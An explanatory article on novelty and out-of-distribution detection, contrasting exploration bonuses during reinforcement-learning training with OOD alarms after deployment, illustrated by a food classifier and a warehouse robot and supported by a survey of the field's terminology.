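# Novelty Detection for Exploration and Out-of-Distribution Detection at Test Time

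## How a learning system meets unfamiliar situations during and after training

Novelty detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are families of machine learning methods for recognising when an input or situation is unlike the data a system learned from. Both compare the new case with a record of past experience, called the reference data. They usually produce a single novelty score, which rises as the case becomes less similar to that data. The score has two main uses. During training, it can help steer a system towards situations where it still has something to learn. After training, a high score can serve as a warning that the system has left the conditions it learned in and that users should not rely on its output.

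### A food classifier and a warehouse robot

In supervised classification a program learns from examples with known answers. Suppose a company wants an app that names the dish in a photograph. Its engineers collect photographs, attach a label to each ("pizza", "ramen", "salad") and adjust a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write the training set as pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$ of inputs and labels, each an independent draw from one unknown probability distribution. Training looks for a rule $h$ with a small average penalty on those pairs,

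$$R_{\text{emp}}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. What the company cares about is the average penalty on photographs that users will send later. The training average is a fair guide to that only while the later photographs come from the same distribution.

Once the engineers release the app, it is in deployment, or test time, and the network normally no longer learns. It outputs a probability for each dish on its list, and since the probabilities add up to one, every picture gets a dish. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a user who uploads a selfie, which a good food classifier should reject instead of labeling as food. The network's confidence is a poor way to catch such pictures, because it can be high even when the network is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman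 reproduce two test images that EfficientNet, an image network, misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, without being given the correct actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. For a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse, the parts might look like this.

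| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | the situation at one moment | position, battery charge, load |
| Action, $a$ | something the agent can do | drive on, turn, lift, set down |
| Reward, $R(s,a)$ | a number that scores an action in a state | +10 for a delivery, −50 for a collision |
| Transition function, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and action | "drive on" moves the robot a metre ahead 98 times in 100; otherwise the wheels slip |
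| Policy, $\pi$ | the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes | at this junction, with a full load, turn left |

The robot receives only camera images and wheel readings, not the state itself. Many papers assume that the state can be fully determined from these observations, which makes the problem a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field.

The aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over time, so a good policy will sometimes pass up an immediate reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes a state's reward from its value. The value also counts the rewards that tend to follow, so a state that earns little by itself can still be worth reaching. For example, an empty aisle gives the robot no reward, but it may be the short cut to the loading dock. At the start of training, the robot has no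 information about short cuts. If it always repeats the best route so far, it will never find a better one, but if it only tries new routes, it will deliver few parcels. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation dilemma. The simplest way to explore is to pick some actions at random, but this works badly when the useful place is many steps away.

The robot also differs from the food app in that its policy helps produce its own inputs, whereas a classifier's inputs come from outside. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a set of standard tests for detectors on such agents, treats agents separately from image classifiers because every action changes the next state and therefore the mix of states the agent later visits. This is a hazard after deployment, because one wrong turn can put the robot among shelves it has rarely seen, where its next turn is less reliable too.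 It is useful during training, because the robot can drive to such shelves and collect the data it lacks, which the food app cannot do.

### How the world can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met later. Researchers distinguish two main kinds for classifiers. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relationship between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a pizza photographed by candlelight should still be labeled as pizza. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, as when a food classifier receives a selfie or a dish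 that was not among its training classes.

A classifier should respond differently to covariate shift and to new classes. Yang and colleagues note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a classifier still gets the right answer, since the set of possible answers has not changed. When an input belongs to a new class, none of those answers is right, so the classifier should not make a prediction.

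An agent has no labels, so this pair of terms does not carry over directly. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a division by which part of the loop has changed. An observation shift alters what the agent senses and leaves the workings of the world alone. Their example is a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which distorts every frame in the same way, unlike random noise that comes and goes. A dynamics shift alters the transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the way the world responds to actions. (They call the two "sensory" and "semantic" anomalies; the names in this field are a subject of dispute.)

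Worn tyres would create an unfamiliar situation for the warehouse robot. It brakes where it always brakes but slides half a metre too far. Each camera image may look ordinary, because the unusual part is the combination of state, action and next state. A detector that examines one image at a time would then miss the change. Hodge and colleagues also use tyre friction as their example.

Mittag and colleagues simulate a range of such faults. For sensing faults, they add noise to readings or set some of them to zero, as a failing sensor might. For dynamics faults, they stretch the agent's movements to imitate a change in mass or friction, or jam an actuator so that it repeats an old action whatever the policy commands. They also simulate a sensing delay by replacing each observation with one from a few steps earlier. This fault is as hard to see as the worn tyres because each reading is normal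 apart from being late.

An agent can also leave its training distribution when nothing is broken. A robot with a clean lens and good tyres may turn into an aisle it never entered during training. The states there are new to it, so its policy must extrapolate.

### Ignorance and chance

Unfamiliar cases matter because a system usually lacks knowledge about them. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, as distinct from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two questions, whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would answer the second question, but no further information would improve the forecast of a fair coin.

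The robot has both kinds of uncertainty. If a certain kind of parcel slips from its gripper one time in twenty, the robot can estimate that rate very accurately after thousands of lifts, but it still can't be sure whether the next parcel will slip. The robot also doesn't know whether the far aisle leads to the dock, but that isn't a matter of chance, and it doesn't know only because it hasn't been there.

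*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data is added, even though epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the kind that more data would reduce. In the paper's construction, each input is either 0 or 1, and someone tosses a fair coin once and hides the result. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fresh, independent coin toss. At input 1, the label equals the hidden result. The learner therefore has one bit of uncertainty about the label at input 1, which a single example at that input would remove but a million more examples at input 0 would not reduce.

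Young also considers a training set in which a small share of examples comes from input 1. If that share is one in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the first 5,000 examples came from input 1, in which case the learner has made no progress on the question. This is a good part of the case for deliberate exploration. The robot may learn nothing about the far aisle from more laps of the familiar ones, and it may take a very long time to get there by wandering at random.

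An input can be novel even when the model's epistemic uncertainty about it is low. For example, a classifier may have learned enough about pizza to correctly label a photograph of one taken by candlelight, even though the photograph is unlike those it was trained on.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a novelty score into an alarm, engineers choose a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. A false alarm occurs when the detector flags an in-distribution case, and a missed detection occurs when it fails to flag an OOD case. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections.

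Suppose three in-distribution cases score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD cases score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.35, the detector catches all three OOD cases but raises a false alarm on the in-distribution case that scored 0.6. At 0.65, it raises no false alarms but misses the OOD case that scored 0.4. At 0.5, it makes both mistakes, so a threshold between two others can be worse than either.

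Researchers use the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD case above a random in-distribution case. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With only six cases, we can work it out by hand by comparing every OOD score with every in-distribution score and writing 1 where the OOD score is higher.

| | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
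|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OOD 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OOD 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of OOD cases caught against the share of in-distribution cases flagged as the threshold falls from its highest value. Here it rises to 2/3 before the first false alarm, moves right by 1/3, then rises to 1 and stays there for the remaining 2/3. The area under it is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1, which is 8/9 again.

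Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall a classical result that no score gives a better trade-off between missed out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and false alarms than the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$. This ratio measures how much more probable an input is under the OOD distribution than under the training distribution. Engineers who build a detector before deployment seldom know the OOD distribution $p_{\text{ood}}$, so in practice they use some measure of distance from the reference data.

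AUROC also averages over thresholds that no one would use, while a deployed detector uses only one. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited anomaly detectors for surveillance video at ten frames a second, with the threshold set to catch 90% of the anomalous frames. Even on footage from the same dataset the detectors had learned from, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000 frames. The audit describes this as what an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 means in practice when anomalies are rare. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise engineers to specify a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

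### The unfamiliar aisle

Put the robot at the mouth of an aisle that is missing from its reference data, and let its novelty score rise.

If the robot is still in training, the engineers want it to enter the aisle. They add the score to its reward as an exploration bonus, which gives it a reason to visit unfamiliar places even when there is no parcel to collect. The robot drives down the aisle, finds out what is at the other end, and adds the aisle to its reference data. On later visits the score is lower, so the bonus is smaller.

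After deployment, the engineers want the robot to stay out of unfamiliar situations, so it stops and calls for help once the score passes the threshold. Other systems respond differently, such as the self-driving car mentioned by Nasvytis and colleagues, which parks itself at the roadside. A robot can also ask for help too often. If it called an operator at every unusual shadow, the operator would soon switch off its alarm. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) examines when an agent should act alone and when it should hand control to an expert, assuming that each request is a burden.

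## How one novelty score does two different jobs

Suppose the warehouse robot works in four places, and a program counts its visits to each of them during training. For a place with $N$ earlier visits, the program computes the novelty score

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

| Place | Visits so far, $N$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 899 | 0.033 |
| Packing area | 99 | 0.1 |
| Cold store | 8 | 0.333 |
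| Annex | 0 | 1 |

The square root has a statistical basis. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent's uncertainty about the results of an action shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as much experience. In large problems an agent seldom meets the same state twice, so practical exploration methods replace the count with an estimate, but plain counting is enough for four places.

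### A bonus during training, an alarm afterwards

During training, the engineers use the score as an exploration bonus. If we ignore parcels for now to isolate the bonus's effect, the robot always goes where the score is highest. Its first trip is to the annex. That visit lowers the annex's score to 0.707, the next lowers it to 0.577, and after eight visits the annex ties with the cold store at 0.333. The robot then divides its trips between the two. After 190 trips in all, the annex and the cold store have 99 visits each, the same as the packing area, and all three score 0.1. The robot now has data on every place, and the bonus no longer gives it a strong reason to prefer any of them.

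Suppose instead that training ended before the robot reached the annex. The engineers freeze the policy and the counts at the values in the table, and the robot raises an alarm wherever the score is 0.5 or more. No alarm sounds in the main aisle, the packing area or the cold store. In the annex the score is 1, so the alarm sounds on the first visit and still sounds on the hundredth. This is correct, because the policy has still learned nothing from the annex.

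If someone forgets to switch the counter off, the annex scores 1, 0.707, 0.577, 0.5 and 0.447 on the first five visits. The alarm sounds on the first four and then stops, only because the visit count has risen. The policy hasn't changed, so it is no more reliable on the fifth visit than on the first.

*Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, 2000) reports the same effect on a real robot. The robot followed a corridor wall for ten metres at a time while a novelty filter scored its sonar readings from 1 (completely new) down to about 0.05 (familiar). The researchers alternated runs in which the filter learned with runs in which they froze it. Once the whole corridor had become familiar, they opened a door. The highest score on the next frozen run was 0.65. After two learning runs it was 0.05, although the robot's wall-following routine,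 which they had trained beforehand, had not changed.

### Which experience the score should reflect

An exploration bonus needs reference data that grow, because its purpose is to send the robot to places it has not yet learned about. If the counts were frozen, the annex would keep its score of 1 and the robot would go there on every trip.

An alarm's reference data should instead match the experience the policy has learned from. They stay fixed only because a deployed policy normally does. If the engineers retrain the policy on data from the annex, they should also add those data to the reference data. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) expect robots to need such retraining regularly, though far less often than they make decisions.

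Even with a fixed record, we must choose which experience to include. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew trained ten policies in each of six simulated environments, froze them, and then fitted detectors to runs collected from the frozen policies. Such a record shows where the finished policy goes, which may be a small part of where the robot went during training. Suppose the robot made all 99 of its visits to the packing area early in training, and its final policy never goes there. The training count gives the packing area a score of 0.1, but a count from the finished policy's runs gives it a score of 1. The second score is probably safer if the robot has since forgotten what it learned about packing.

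Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, describe a filter whose record of past inputs fades, so the novelty score of a rarely seen feature rises again over time. This is appropriate for an alarm only if the policy also forgets those features.

Researchers have turned an exploration bonus into an alarm by changing how they handle the reference data. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train one neural network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights. The first network copies poorly on observations unlike those it has learned from, so its error can serve as a novelty score. It keeps learning from whatever the agent encounters. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) apply this score to robots that learn from human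 demonstrations. They train the copying network once on successful runs, freeze it, and then use further successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

### A familiar place where an action has a new effect

So far the program has counted only visits to places. Suppose that during training the robot chose "drive on" 99 times in the main aisle and arrived in the packing area each time. After deployment, someone locks a gate between the two. Now when the robot chooses "drive on", it stays in the main aisle. It could keep pushing against the gate without triggering an alarm, because the main aisle is its most familiar place.

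| What the program counts | Times in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| State: main aisle | 899 | 0.033 |
| State and action: main aisle, "drive on" | 99 | 0.1 |
| Transition: main aisle, "drive on", still in main aisle | 0 | 1 |

To detect the locked gate, the program has to include the next state in what it counts. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) treat the annex and the gate as different types of OOD problem. In the annex, the agent reaches a state it saw too rarely in training, whereas the gate is a dynamics shift.

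Transition counts can miss a change in how often a familiar failure happens. If the gate had jammed 8 times during training, the failed transition would score 0.333, too low for any single failure to set off the alarm, even if the gate now jammed every time. The program would have to add up evidence over several steps to detect the change.

Detectors for more realistic agents use a learned model of the transitions instead of counts, and such a model can miss the annex. "Drive on" may move the robot a metre ahead there, as it does everywhere else. A model that learned this in the other three places will predict the move correctly, so a detector based on prediction error will give it a low score. Mittag and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a second score for unusual combinations of state and action. It gave no discernible improvement on the faults they simulated, but those were sensor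 faults and a stuck actuator. The tests did not cover a fully working agent that wanders into new territory.

Scoring transitions rather than states doesn't distinguish detection from exploration. An exploring robot can also earn a bonus for an unfamiliar transition, and it would have had good reason to investigate the gate if the gate had been there during training.

### Amounts and thresholds

When the robot pursued the bonus alone, only the ranking of the four places affected where it went. Once there are parcels, the size of the bonus matters too. Suppose each visit to the main aisle earns a reward of 0.2, and the robot looks only one trip ahead. With its bonus, the main aisle is worth 0.233. The annex is worth more than that for its first 18 visits, so the robot makes all of them before it returns to the main aisle.

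Replacing the score with $1/(N+1)$ leaves the ranking of the four places unchanged, but the robot now returns to the main aisle after only 4 visits to the annex. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng (2009) that a bonus that shrinks as fast as $1/N$ cannot guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little. The size of a bonus can also vary greatly between environments and over the course of training, so Burda and colleagues divide theirs by a running estimate of its spread.

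None of this affects an alarm. A score of $1/(N+1)$ with a threshold of 0.25 flags exactly the same places as $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ with a threshold of 0.5, those with three visits or fewer. An alarm depends instead on where the threshold falls among the scores of ordinary cases. Suppose the deployed robot divides its time among the places as it did in training. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the cold store, which accounts for 0.8% of its visits. A threshold of 0.05 would also flag the packing area, and the robot would raise an alarm on more than a tenth of its visits.

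RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, describes novelty detection as anomaly detection without the final thresholding step, and gives exploration in reinforcement learning as one of its uses. But using a threshold for detection and not for exploration is mostly a matter of custom. In *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000), Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro built a small robot that turned towards the most novel of several flashing lights, but ignored any light that scored below a "boredom threshold" of 0.4. Conversely, a deployed robot could slow down gradually as its novelty score rose, without any threshold. A yes-or-no decision is necessary only when the response is all or nothing, such as a call to an operator.

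### Seeking, avoiding and choosing the next input

According to Prashant and colleagues, the two main reasons to measure uncertainty in reinforcement learning are to encourage exploration and to avoid uncertain situations, and OOD detection is closer to the second. An exploration bonus attracts the agent by definition, but an OOD alarm does not have to make the agent avoid anything. The alarm is a reason to rely less on the policy, and people can act on it in several ways.

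One way is to switch to a different controller. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) studies a learned policy that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. When a novelty detector flags the network conditions as unfamiliar three times in a row, the system switches to a simple, well-tested rule. It stays in the unfamiliar conditions because it cannot leave the network. An alarm can even mark something people hope to find. Marsland and colleagues suggest that an inspection robot could learn a section of a building known to be free of defects, then travel through the rest and report anything new.

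Another difference is that exploration requires control over the next input and detection does not. A bonus works only if the robot can act on it, by going to the annex instead of the main aisle. It would be pointless in the food app, which can't choose its next input. An alarm works in either setting. A deployed robot does choose its next input, but its policy doesn't use the score to do so, at least until the alarm sounds.

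### Errors that correct themselves

An exploring robot chooses its own data, so by acting on some of its mistakes it collects the evidence that corrects them. Suppose the program loses the count of 899 visits to the main aisle and records 0 instead. During training, the robot then splits its first trips between the annex and the main aisle, as if both were new. After eight wasted visits to the main aisle, that aisle scores no higher than the cold store, and the error matters less with each later trip.

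Suppose the program records the main aisle correctly but also records 899 visits to the annex that never took place. The annex then scores 0.033, and the bonus gives the robot no reason to go there until the cold store and the packing area have 899 visits each, which takes 1,691 trips. A score that is too low keeps the robot away from the place where it could discover the mistake, whereas a score that is too high sends it there.

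Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes learners that pursue what seems good and avoid what seems bad, so they correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell extends the theory to learners that sample a poor-looking option less often but don't give it up. This is closer to the robot's case, since the robot does eventually reach the annex.

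In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the helpful half of this effect in reinforcement learning "corrective feedback". Their basic example is an agent that chooses between actions and sees the reward immediately. If it overestimates an action's reward, it tries that action, sees the true reward and lowers its estimate. The new data makes this correction possible. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) examines agents that learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions themselves. They may overestimate actions that are missing from the data, and because they never see the results of those actions, the error can spread to their estimates for other states. These agents cannot correct themselves in this way, even though they are still in training.

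Collecting more data does not always reduce an agent's errors or its novelty bonus. In Q-learning, a common family of methods, an agent updates its estimate for one state from its own estimates for later states. Kumar and colleagues show that if those later estimates are wrong, more visits to the first state do not help, and the error there can even grow. The bonus can also stay high. If it is the error in predicting the next observation, a television showing random static earns a high bonus indefinitely, because no number of visits makes static predictable. Burda and colleagues designed their fixed random network partly to avoid this problem.

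The counts are frozen after deployment, so both mistakes remain. If the program has lost the main aisle's visits, the robot raises a false alarm each time it goes there, which is about 89% of the time if it moves around as it did in training. If the program has credited the annex with 899 visits, the robot never raises an alarm there. An operator who answers several hundred false alarms from the main aisle will probably soon look for a fault in the counter and correct it, but a missed detection doesn't alert anyone. In both uses, a score that is too low tends to last longer than one that is too high. Exploration can correct an excessive score by itself, whereas an alarm system needs someone to notice the error.

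An error that corrects itself can still do serious damage. If the annex contains an open stairwell, a real robot may break its chassis on the first visit, while a simulated one can start again. The harm from an alarm's errors also depends on the setting. In the streaming system of Rotman and colleagues, both kinds of error are tolerable. A false alarm gives viewers the simple rule when the learned policy would have served them better, and a missed detection leaves the learned policy running in conditions where it often does worse than the rule. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that fails to detect a pedestrian, which could be disastrous. They argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by their effect on the whole robot.

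An alarm can correctly detect novelty and still be a nuisance, because the robot's policy may work well in a new annex that resembles the main aisle. Römer and colleagues therefore predict a failure only when the observations have been unfamiliar for some time and the policy's uncertainty about which actions to take is also high.

### Measures of success

Researchers usually judge an exploration bonus by what the agent achieves with it. Burda and colleagues report the agent's game score and the number of rooms it found in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where rewards are rare. For a detector, the usual measures are the share of OOD cases it catches, its false alarms, and the delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm.

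Delay means little by itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a useless detector can achieve a low detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run. Still, delay is more closely tied to what the score is used for than the other measures are. A warning about the stairwell has no value after the robot has fallen in, whereas a bonus that takes effect late mostly makes training longer.

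The remaining differences between the two jobs are largely a matter of custom, and some researchers have evaluated a score for one job in the way usually used for the other. Rotman and colleagues judged three detectors by the quality of the video that viewers received. They set the thresholds so that all three systems performed equally well under the training conditions, then compared them under other conditions. Burda and colleagues tested their bonus as a novelty score on images of handwritten digits before giving it to an agent. The copying network's error on new images of a digit was lower when it had learned from more examples of that digit.

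| | Exploration bonus during training | OOD alarm after deployment | Purpose or custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Grow with each visit | Stay fixed | Purpose for the bonus. An alarm needs data that match what the policy has learned, and these stay fixed only while the policy does. |
| Response to a high score | Seek the situation | Avoid it, hand over control or report it | Seeking follows from purpose. Avoidance is one customary response among several. |
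| Form of the result | A ranking, or an amount added to the reward | Yes or no | Custom, unless the response is all or nothing. |
| Choice of next input | The agent chooses, partly by the score | The policy or the outside world chooses, without the score | Purpose for the bonus. An alarm works either way. |
| Score too high | Wasted visit; usually corrects itself | False alarm; repeats until someone intervenes | Self-correction follows from new data. The cost depends on the setting. |
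| Score too low | Neglected place; may last a long time | Missed detection; lasts until someone finds it | As above. |
| Measure of success | Reward and coverage | Detection rate, false alarms and delay | Mostly custom, though a warning has to come in time. |

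## What researchers mean by novelty, anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

The terms "novelty detection", "anomaly detection" and "OOD detection" come from fields that developed separately, and their meanings overlap. Many papers on novelty detection are about systems that have finished training, and some of them describe the same task as papers on OOD detection or anomaly detection. A paper's title is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its detector scores places to explore or warns of unfamiliar inputs after training.

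### An older meaning, after training

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar's *Anomaly Detection* (2009) traces the search for outliers back to nineteenth-century statistics and lists some of the names different fields have given them, including "surprises", "peculiarities" and "contaminants". Separately, in the 1950s, the physiologist E. N. Sokolov studied the orienting response, an animal's reaction to an unfamiliar sight or sound. The reaction weakens as the stimulus repeats, which is called habituation. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro used this effect in the filter on their corridor robot.

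In *Novelty detection*, Markou and Singh (2003) define the task as identifying new or unknown data that a machine learning system did not encounter during training. They consider it a basic requirement of a good classifier, because test data sometimes contain objects that were unknown when the model was trained. The task is done at test time, and its name was in use well before "OOD detection", a term that, according to Yang and colleagues, first appeared in 2017.

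A typical application was monitoring a critical system such as a jet engine. Engineers had many recordings of healthy engines but too few failures to model each kind of fault, so they modelled only healthy engines and flagged any recording that did not fit the model. Researchers also call this one-class classification. This kind of monitor is much more like the warehouse robot's alarm than its exploration bonus, because it does not affect which engine is recorded next.

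### Five names and four questions

By 2021, researchers were using at least five names for closely related tasks. Yang and colleagues sorted these tasks by four criteria: whether the detector looks for covariate shift or semantic shift, whether the familiar data contain one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it learns from one set of data and is then applied to another or receives all the data at once.

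| Task | Shift to detect | Familiar data | Must also classify? | Separate training and test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one group | No | Yes |
| Semantic anomaly detection | Semantic | One class or several | No | Yes |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | One class or several | No | Yes |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several classes | Yes | Yes |
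| OOD detection | Usually semantic | Usually several classes | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes |
| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the data | No | No |

Handwritten digits can illustrate most of the table. Suppose a program is trained on images of the digits 0 to 5 and then tested on all ten digits. A novelty detector only has to detect whether a digit is new. An open-set recogniser also has to identify which of the six familiar digits an image shows, if it isn't new. In outlier detection, the program gets a set of sevens with a few fours mixed in and has to find the fours without having been given a clean set of sevens first.

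Open-set recognition and OOD detection have nearly identical rows because they are the same problem in classification. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to habit. Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into familiar and unfamiliar, as with the digits, whereas OOD researchers treat a whole dataset as familiar and take unfamiliar inputs from other datasets.

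None of the four questions covers what the score is used for. The last one comes closest, but it allows only for a finished training set or a complete collection of data. An exploring robot has neither, because its data arrive one trip at a time and the score helps decide what it collects next. The table therefore has no row for exploration. Even novelty detection, which might seem the closest fit, doesn't cover it, because it is defined as detecting test samples that belong to none of the training categories.

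### Novelty or anomaly?

The rows for novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection are identical. Yang and colleagues find that the two differ in motivation. People who look for anomalies tend to think of errors, fraud or malice, while people who look for novelties regard them as material for learning. A novel sample might go to a specialist for analysis or into the next round of training, which sounds much like exploration. But the difference in motivation does not affect the formal definition, the evaluation or even the choice of applications, since the survey lists video surveillance under both.

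Chandola and colleagues had offered a version of the distinction that is easier to check. Novel patterns, such as a new topic of discussion in a newsgroup, typically become part of the model of normal data after detection, whereas anomalies typically do not. An outsider can verify this by comparing the reference data before and after a detection. The researcher's attitude is less useful for telling the two apart, because Chandola and colleagues describe anomalies, too, as interesting to the analyst.

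Adding a new topic to the model expands the reference data, as exploration does. But the newsgroup program waits for messages and learns from the unusual ones, while the warehouse robot goes out to find unusual places. Yang and colleagues separate even passive learning from detection. They call a system that detects new classes, labels them and keeps learning "open-world recognition", and they describe it as novelty detection combined with incremental learning.

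In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) instead distinguish novelty detection from anomaly detection by the quality of the training data. In novelty detection the training data are all normal, while in anomaly detection they are unfiltered and may include a few abnormal cases. Suppose the engine company has checked every recording in its training set and never adds a flagged recording to it. Its program performs novelty detection according to Salehi and colleagues but anomaly detection according to Chandola and colleagues. Salehi and colleagues complain that the literature still does not use the two terms properly.

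Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, treat anomaly, outlier and novelty detection as three names for finding cases that deviate strongly from the majority. Unlike the other surveys, they also connect detection with exploration. Among possible new applications they discuss "curiosity learning", the use of exploration bonuses where rewards are rare. They regard the states that receive a bonus as similar to anomalies, and suggest using anomaly detectors to generate bonuses and curiosity methods to build anomaly detectors.

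The two cases are similar, but the rarity has different causes. Fraudulent payments are rare because few customers commit fraud, and a better detector does not make them common. The warehouse annex is rare in the robot's records only because the robot has hardly been there, and a working exploration bonus leads the robot to visit it until it is no longer rare.

### When the list of classes replaces the training data

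The boundaries have shifted since 2021, mainly because of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Given a list of class names, it can sort pictures into those classes without further training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted the papers in leading venues up to June 2024 that applied such models to each task. They found 13 on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, and none on open-set recognition. They conclude that OOD detection has absorbed open-set recognition and that work on novelty detection in this sense has become inactive, partly because results on the common one-class tests had already reached about 99%.

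The meaning of "out-of-distribution" also changes with CLIP. Miyai and colleagues define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, regardless of what CLIP was trained on. Suppose the makers of the food app replace their network with CLIP and give it a list of dishes. A selfie is then OOD even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of selfies, so the detector no longer tests whether an input is unlike the training data.

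### What the words mean for an agent

The survey's terms don't fit reinforcement learning well because semantic shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the distribution of classes, and an agent's data contain no $Y$. Yang and colleagues recognized part of this problem and suggested that, for agents that play games, "distribution" should mean the distribution of inputs, and the agent should refuse to act in any environment that differs from the one it was trained in.

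This strict rule would stop the warehouse robot whenever someone changed the colour of the lamps, even if the robot could still drive well. The other suggested definition applies more widely. It classes an input as OOD if the model cannot generalise to it, or if the model's users do not want it to try. But applying that definition to a robot requires some knowledge of where its policy generalises, which is much of what the engineers wanted to learn from the detector.

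Nasvytis and colleagues redefine a sensory anomaly as an observation shift and a semantic anomaly as a dynamics shift. "Generalized OOD detection" covers both. They add that a sensory anomaly may hide part of the state, which turns the agent's Markov decision process into a partially observable one.

Two of their test environments illustrate the distinction. Both use the same kind of random noise. In one, the simulator computes the next state correctly and then adds noise to what the agent sees, so the robot may appear to be ten centimetres to the left of where it is. In the other, the simulator adds noise to the state itself before computing what happens next, so the robot may actually be ten centimetres further left.

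The new definitions were meant to tidy up earlier ones, which Nasvytis and colleagues review. Müller and colleagues called everything anomaly detection and never used the term OOD. Danesh and Fern called the whole task "out-of-distribution dynamics detection", even when the fault was in a sensor. Haider and colleagues reserved "OOD" for severe changes that affect how the environment works, which left detectors of sensor faults without a separate name.

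| Source | Observation shift, such as a faulty sensor | Dynamics shift, such as changed gravity | Name for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Anomaly | Anomaly | Anomaly detection |
| Danesh and Fern | Sensor-injected anomaly | Dynamics-injected anomaly | OOD dynamics detection |
| Haider and colleagues | No separate term | Semantic anomaly | OOD detection |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Sensory anomaly | Semantic anomaly | Generalized OOD detection |

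One argument for having both terms is that the two faults can occur together. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice spoils the camera images and makes the road slippery. They argue that a good detector should be able to pick up either fault.

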